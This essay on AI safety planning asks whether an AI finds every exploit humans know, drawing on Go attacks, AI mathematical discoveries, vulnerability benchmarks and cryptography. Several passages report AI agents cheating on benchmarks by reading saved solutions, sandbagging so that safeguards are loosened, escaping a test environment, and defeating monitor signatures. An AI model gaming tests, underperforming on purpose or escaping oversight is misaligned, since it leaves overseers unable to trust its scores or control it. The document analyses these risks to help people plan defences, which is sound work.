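These stories show that an AI can find strategies people hadn't found. They don't show how often this happens, because Dharna and colleagues selected cases for being surprising and had no reason to count the systems that overlooked something. A program can also invent a brilliant move and miss an ordinary one, so we can't infer from Move 37 (the shoulder hit) whether an AI will find every strategy humans can find.

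Silver's account of a later program, AlphaGo Zero, is more relevant. It learned by playing against itself for 40 days, and he says that in that time it discovered all the *joseki* (standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board) that people play. It later dropped some of them in favour of sequences that nobody had known. This closely matches both claims, but Silver was recalling the project in an interview, and joseki are only one part of the game.

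Go also provides a clear example of both claims failing. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a superhuman program in 14 of 15 games by gradually surrounding a ring of its stones, a danger that ordinary players would have noticed. Another program had discovered the tactic by playing against a superhuman one. Developers then trained their programs to resist it, but researchers reported in 2024 that newly trained attacking programs could still beat every defence they tested.

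### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 an AI helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that mathematicians had missed for decades. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of n numbers into another by adding and multiplying. At each point, a map has a Jacobian determinant, which describes how it stretches space nearby. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse within a small enough neighbourhood of that point. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*).

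On 20 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a map of three variables with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map has an inverse. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). An inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points, which is impossible, so the conjecture is false.

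Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge got the problem from Akhil Mathew, a Chicago mathematician, and thanked "fable" (Anthropic's Claude Fable) for working on it during the World Cup final. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

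The counterexample is in A, but people had failed to add it to H. Tao noted that it is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. This supports the warning that a failed human search proves little, even when many experts have looked for a long time and would recognise the answer at once. It is not evidence for or against inclusion or dominance, because nobody tested whether Fable would also find what mathematicians already knew.

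### Flaws in software

Computer security is a better place to test inclusion, because people keep records of the flaws they have found. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. It separated the skill of discovering software flaws from that of turning a known flaw into a working attack.

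The strongest evidence that AI systems find the strategies humans find comes from SCONE-Bench, a test Anthropic built from 405 smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. These contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on the Ethereum network. A model receives a contract's code and has to find and exploit a flaw, with eight attempts per contract in Epoch AI's scoring. Epoch AI scores Mythos Preview at 100 percent because Anthropic stated that the model had exploited every vulnerability it tested.

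The model came close to finding every hole on a list of ones people had already found. But thefts from smart contracts attract attention, so it may have read about some of them during training. This matters little for the planning rule, but it makes the result weaker evidence about whether a model would find holes that an engineer has noticed and told nobody about.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at building attacks. Its lead at discovering flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted about 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest monthly number before the model's announcement. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use to the organisations searching for flaws, and older models might have found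 many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it hadn't found any new classes of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI tools, and Epoch AI takes the result as a sign that earlier systems had found the flaws Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so the one it found could be most of what was left or a small part of it.

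The most useful evidence on dominance comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 898 real flaws, each with a description and an input that triggers it. Agents had two hours per flaw to turn it into an attack that could read a protected secret. Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 cases, but in 69 of these it used a flaw other than the intended one. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 cases, 90 of them through another flaw.

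Usually the agent noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying. Occasionally it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the program for others. In those cases, a defender who had predicted the attack from the known flaw would have been wrong, and the attacker would have succeeded.

The models also missed flaws that other models could exploit. Only Mythos Preview exploited 56 of the intended flaws, and only GPT-5.5 exploited 26 others. The time limit probably caused some failures, since Mythos Preview was still succeeding on more tasks when given six hours. The researchers had no working human attack for many of the tasks, so the number of failures doesn't measure how often the models did worse than people.

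A weaker model's failures can also quickly become a poor guide to what AI can do. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, with its normal defences switched on. Of the eight publicly available models, only GPT-5.5 was able to run code of its own choosing, and it did so with one flaw, while Mythos Preview did so with 18.

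### Finding a hole and using it

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which agents using newer models had passed benchmark tasks, looking for evidence of deliberate cheating. In many of the cheats, the agent read the correct solution in a project's saved history.

On the programming benchmark SWEBench Pro, the researchers compared each company's earlier models on tasks that all of those models had passed. Cheating rose from 24 percent of 49 tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Fable 5, and from 2 percent of 104 tasks for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models passed fewer tasks and cheated much less often on those they passed. Fable 5.1 cheated on 11 percent of 36 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of 96. The smaller set of tasks explains only a little of the drop from Fable 5 to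 Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the same 36.

Luo and colleagues measured what the models did, not what they could have found, so their figures don't establish that the newest models had lost the ability to find the holes. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the 13 tasks that it passed and Fable 5.1 failed. Fable 5.1 may have seen the same shortcuts and left them alone, even if that meant failing, or it may never have looked. The figures don't show which. The models also ran under different conditions, including different access to the internet.

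### What a decisive test would need

A good test of whether an AI finds every strategy humans can find would start with a new computer system and a large group of people searching it for exploits. The organisers would record every exploit the people found, however odd. The test would also need exploits that nobody had planted, because designers tend to plant the kinds they already have in mind.

The model must not have had access to the list or anything based on it. That rules out public collections of old flaws, and the system has to be newer than the model's training data. The model would work without internet access, as in Epoch AI's research test. The organisers would also need to check the system for accidental clues, such as a note in a project file that describes the flaw.

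The model also needs a reason to use an exploit. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and some other models often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was harmless. Counting these cases as failures to find an exploit would confuse willingness with ability. Organisers could train the model to aim for a high score in this system and tell it that any method is allowed. They would still have to consider whether it was deliberately underperforming.

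The model would need thousands of attempts, because 49 failures prove so little. Once it has found an easy exploit, it is unlikely to look for a harder one, so the organisers would have to block each exploit it uses and run it again until the only ones left are those that people found and the model keeps missing.

The same experiment would then test dominance. If the model can still earn an equally good score another way, missing the human exploit has not lowered its score. If it scores less than the remaining exploit would give it, both claims are false for that model in that system.

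If a model found all 300 exploits on a list, and the list were a fair sample of what people can find, the model could still be missing up to about 1 percent of the rest, at the 95 percent confidence level. A single reliable miss would therefore refute the claim that the model finds every strategy humans can find, but no number of successes would prove it.

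## How strong an assumption a safety plan should make

The software team can decide what to do about its open test files without first settling whether training produces adversaries. It needs rough probabilities and an idea of what a failure would cost. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the team sees a 5 percent chance that the agent would want to use the hole and a 90 percent chance that it would overlook it. A deployment fails only if the agent both wants to use the hole and finds it, which has a probability of

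0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005

or one in 200. Those odds may be acceptable for a single project. But if the company uses the agent on 1,000 projects with the same hole, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

and the company should expect about five failures.

The outcomes may not be independent, since every project uses the same model. If either all the copies try to cheat or none do, there is a 95 percent chance that no project fails and a 5 percent chance that about 100 do. The average is still five failures, but the company will probably see none, and a company that could absorb five might not survive 100.

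### When a known hole can stay open

Closing the hole is worth its cost C if

C < 0.005 × N × L

where N is the number of projects and L is the loss from each failure. If the week's work costs $10,000 and there are 1,000 projects, the team breaks even when each failure costs $2,000. If a failure only means that somebody has to rerun some tests for $200, the expected loss is $1,000 and the repair isn't worth it. If each failure costs $50,000, the expected loss is $250,000. The formula assumes that the repair works completely. If the agent would find another way to cheat half the time, the repair prevents only half the loss, and the break-even point rises to $4,000.

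Averages are a poor guide when nobody can undo a failure. Suppose the company installs repaired software in medical devices on the strength of the test scores, and will accept at most a 1 percent chance of ever shipping a bad repair because of this hole. Each project carries a 0.5 percent risk, so the company reaches its limit after two. To complete 1,000 projects within the limit, it would need an agent whose chance of finding the hole is about one in 5,000 instead of one in ten. The team would have to see roughly 15,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95 percent confident that the chance is that low. Spending a week on the permissions would probably take less effort.

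The team can look up what a week's work costs, but the 90 percent is a guess about how the agent searches. If the true figure is 10 percent, the expected number of failures rises from five to 45. A new model or a web page describing the trick could suddenly change the figure, even if the company's own systems stay the same.

Leaving the hole open is therefore reasonable when the loss is small, people would notice and could reverse it, and the system is too weak to do much else with the access. This doesn't break the planning rule, because the plan still works if the agent finds the hole. Leaving it open is unreasonable when one failure could be permanent, or when the team is relying on the 90 percent to make a large loss look small.

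### What a plan can assume an AI cannot do

Any plan that can't pass the *Omnipotence test* has to assume some limit on the AI. According to Arbital, designers can reasonably estimate an agent's abilities when planning the second line of defence, which has to work if the AI wants something harmful. They may assume that the AI's power is limited and that it has to obey physical laws as people understand them. Some limits have much better support than others, and the table ranks them from best supported to least.

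| The plan assumes the AI can't... | What supports this | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| send more information than a channel carries | Counting | There is another channel |
| guess a random key | Probability | The key wasn't random, or it leaks |
| break a physical law | A long record of experiments | Designers misjudge what the law allows |
| solve a problem that experts believe is hard | Failed attempts and partial mathematical arguments | Somebody finds a faster method |
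| notice a hole that people know about | The AI's record so far | The AI notices it |

The limit on channels holds however intelligent the sender is, as with the oracle's ten yes-or-no answers. The limit on keys is nearly as firm. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second for ten billion years would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a random 128-bit key. But that limit applies only to guessing, and the attacker who timed the password program's replies had a better method.

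Physical laws are based on experiments, not proof, so in principle they could be wrong, but designers are more likely to misapply them. No AI can get a reply from a machine 300 kilometres away in less than two milliseconds, because nothing travels faster than light. But "this computer has no radio, so it can't transmit" is a belief about what the hardware can do, not a physical law, and an AI might know the hardware better than the designers do.

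All three of these limits apply to people as much as to AIs. If an engineer could describe a way around one of them, the team would stop relying on it. But to leave the test files open, the team has to believe that the agent won't manage to do something one of the team's engineers has already done.

Hard problems are less safe to rely on. Relying on them doesn't break the planning rule, because people can't describe a practical way to solve them. But a capable AI may find a method that people have missed.

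### Hard problems that turned out to be easier

Much of the world's encryption depends on such problems. In RSA, a widely used system, each user publishes a number that is the product of two large secret primes. The published number determines the primes, so an attacker with a fast enough way of factoring it could work them out without guessing. Arbital points out that nobody has shown factoring to be hard for ordinary computers, and that a quantum computer could do it quickly. Cryptographers do have mathematical arguments that factoring is probably hard for ordinary computers. Arbital says such reasoning "has sometimes proven reliable", unlike purely verbal arguments that a cipher looks too complicated to break.

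Part of the support is that many people have tried and failed. In notes on several conjectures of this kind, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch listed the failed attempts as a reason for belief but called them "not mathematical evidence". He published the notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), about two years after writing them. He found another reason more compelling for the conjecture that P ≠ NP (that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check), which is that a fast method for one of the central problems would give a fast method for every problem of that type. He had no such reason for a conjecture about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and wished he did.

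By the time he published the notes, AI systems had refuted a well-known conjecture of the same kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. According to the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) on the hardest inputs, for some constant c greater than zero.

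OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October 2026. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog with Gasarch, explained it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

2^(n × log log n / √log n)

The number multiplying n shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still about 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴.

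Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refuted the hypothesis. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies' proofs came with computer-checked versions. Within a month, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

Experts had relied on the hypothesis without being certain of it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of its strong form, but that computer scientists probably wouldn't disprove it in the near future. AI has now refuted the strong form too. Fortnow wrote the same of the unique games conjecture, which OpenAI's AI proved in 2026. The long record of failed attempts had looked much the same for the true conjecture as for the false one.

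The refutation removes the support for results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One such result was that no method of finding k people in a large network who all know one another could do much better than trying every group of k. That may still be true, but it needs a new argument. Fortnow also noted that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a list of cities. P versus NP remained open when he wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026).

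No real 3-SAT problem has become easier either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the about 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

An attack from July 2026 was nearly the opposite. It targeted HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that nobody had deployed but that was fairly far along in evaluation for a future standard. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the scheme's bits of security. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would reduce an impossible amount of work to about seven months on a machine doing a trillion steps a second. A planner who asks only whether a problem is still "exponentially hard" would have been reassured by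 this attack despite the damage it did, and alarmed by the earlier result, which was harmless.

Researchers soon tried the ideas behind the refutation on cryptography. By the end of October, a group in Bochum had posted a subexponential method for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The cryptographer Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to extend the approach to lattice problems, which underlie newer systems. The resulting paper, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), depends on several stated conditions and claims no practical attack, because the method would give an advantage only on astronomically large inputs.

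### The December cryptography statement

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company, using unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected systems or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement whether the weaknesses are related to the October refutation. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or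 elliptic curves is affected.

People who relied on these systems could see no flaw in them, but they were relying on an assumption that was false from the start. It seemed true only because nobody had searched well enough. This matters especially for plans to control AI. If a developer uses an elliptic-curve signature to stop an AI from replacing the program that monitors it, the developer is assuming that the AI can't solve a particular hard problem, when this kind of system has just become good at solving hard problems.

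The replacement standards also depend on hard problems. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical objects that several of those standards use. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of the papers support the security of lattice systems and one describes a new way for quantum computers to attack them. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack only works on lattices of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they are keeping secret are unrelated to these papers.

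A plan can still rely on a problem being hard if people could quickly replace the system when the problem turns out to be easier. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to switch quickly, not faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their systems to the new standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until then, they depend on restricting access to the findings and on nobody else making the same discoveries.

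### How long a test result lasts

Developers can also base an assumption on adversarial tests, in which people or models try to defeat a safeguard. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a flaw, but a run of failures, like the 49 failed attempts on KernelBench, gives only a rough upper bound on how often the same attacker would succeed.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, suggest using money as a rough measure of security. A team might treat a test environment as secure if an agent told to break it has spent $10,000 without succeeding. They say this is no guarantee. If each attempt costs $2, $10,000 pays for 5,000 attempts. An attacker who succeeds on 0.06 percent of attempts would fail all 5,000 about one time in 20, so the team can't comfortably rule that rate out. At that rate, another attacker who spent $10,000 would have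 a 95 percent chance of getting in. If attempts became ten times cheaper, $1,000 would buy the same chance.

The bound stops applying when a new model arrives, because the team has never tested that model. "What was secure yesterday is not secure today," Abdelnabi and colleagues write. They recall that researchers kept using collections of network attacks from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although the collections were obsolete within two years.

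Results about AI can become outdated much faster. On 7 October 2026, Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity) that OpenAI's AI had solved 372 major open problems, which was under 10 percent of those it was given. Nine days later, Anthropic's model found the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Nobody could have predicted from Fortnow's figure which problem would be solved next, even though the figure wasn't wrong.

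Repeated runs matter even when the model stays the same, because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore want developers to report the worst results and the spread as well as the average. An agent that leaves the test files alone in 99 of 100 runs has an excellent average, but at that rate it would alter them about ten times in 1,000 deployments.

They also recommend canaries, hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. The software team could put one in a file that no repair requires. If the value turned up in the agent's output, the team would know the agent was looking in places they had assumed it would ignore. A canary doesn't close the hole, and an agent could read the value without repeating it, but it may show the team, before any scores are corrupted, that their 90 percent is out of date.

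### Three policies

The strictest policy is to assume that the AI finds everything people can find. The best argument for it is that it requires no estimate of the AI's ability. Arbital doubts that anyone can become extremely confident of an upper limit on an advanced agent's power, but a team can list the holes it knows about, and a hole that it closes properly usually stays closed when the next model arrives. The drawback is the time this takes. A team that knows of 40 holes and needs a week for each would spend most of a year on them, including those that could never cause anything worse than a rerun. It might also neglect the search for holes that nobody has noticed yet.

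A developer could instead assume only what somebody has demonstrated. The argument for this is that precautions cause failures of their own. Ryan advised organisations that already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because they are more likely to expose their data through a mistake while hurriedly changing keys than to lose it to the new attack. Waiting works when harm begins only after a demonstration and people can respond in time. It works badly for encrypted messages, because adversaries are already collecting them to decrypt later, as the US National Security Agency warned in its December advisory. It works worst when an AI could first demonstrate a dangerous ability by causing the disaster the plan was meant to prevent.

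Scaling the assumption with measured ability falls between the two. The best argument for it is that it directs effort to the systems that could do the most damage and lets people use weak ones cheaply. Paul Christiano's reply to the *Omnipotence test* supports it, at least where designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap in ability a safeguard can tolerate. But a measurement describes only the model tested, so the policy needs a margin for the time until the next test. Suppose the odds that an agent finds the hole double every four months and the team tests once a year. Between tests, odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, so the chance rises from 10 percent to 47 percent, and the expected number of failures in 1,000 projects rises from five to about 24.

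A strong planning assumption helps only if people act on it when warnings come. OpenAI adopted this kind of margin in December 2025, when it announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, without waiting for evidence that each one did. Seven months later, its agents escaped from a test environment after staff let testing continue despite an alert.

A planner can choose among these policies by considering how bad a failure would be. If the failure would be permanent, the strictest policy is worth the effort, because even small errors in the risk estimates can exceed the acceptable risk. If people can reverse the damage, scaling precautions to the estimated risk avoids work that would prevent little harm. Waiting for a demonstration of the threat makes sense mainly when the precaution is itself dangerous and the threat is still far from practical.

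If developers relax their safeguards for models that do badly in tests, a model that would exploit a hole benefits from doing badly. A larger margin may not fix this weakness in scaling. The software team can accept the risk when being fooled would mean a rerun, but it shouldn't for the medical devices.
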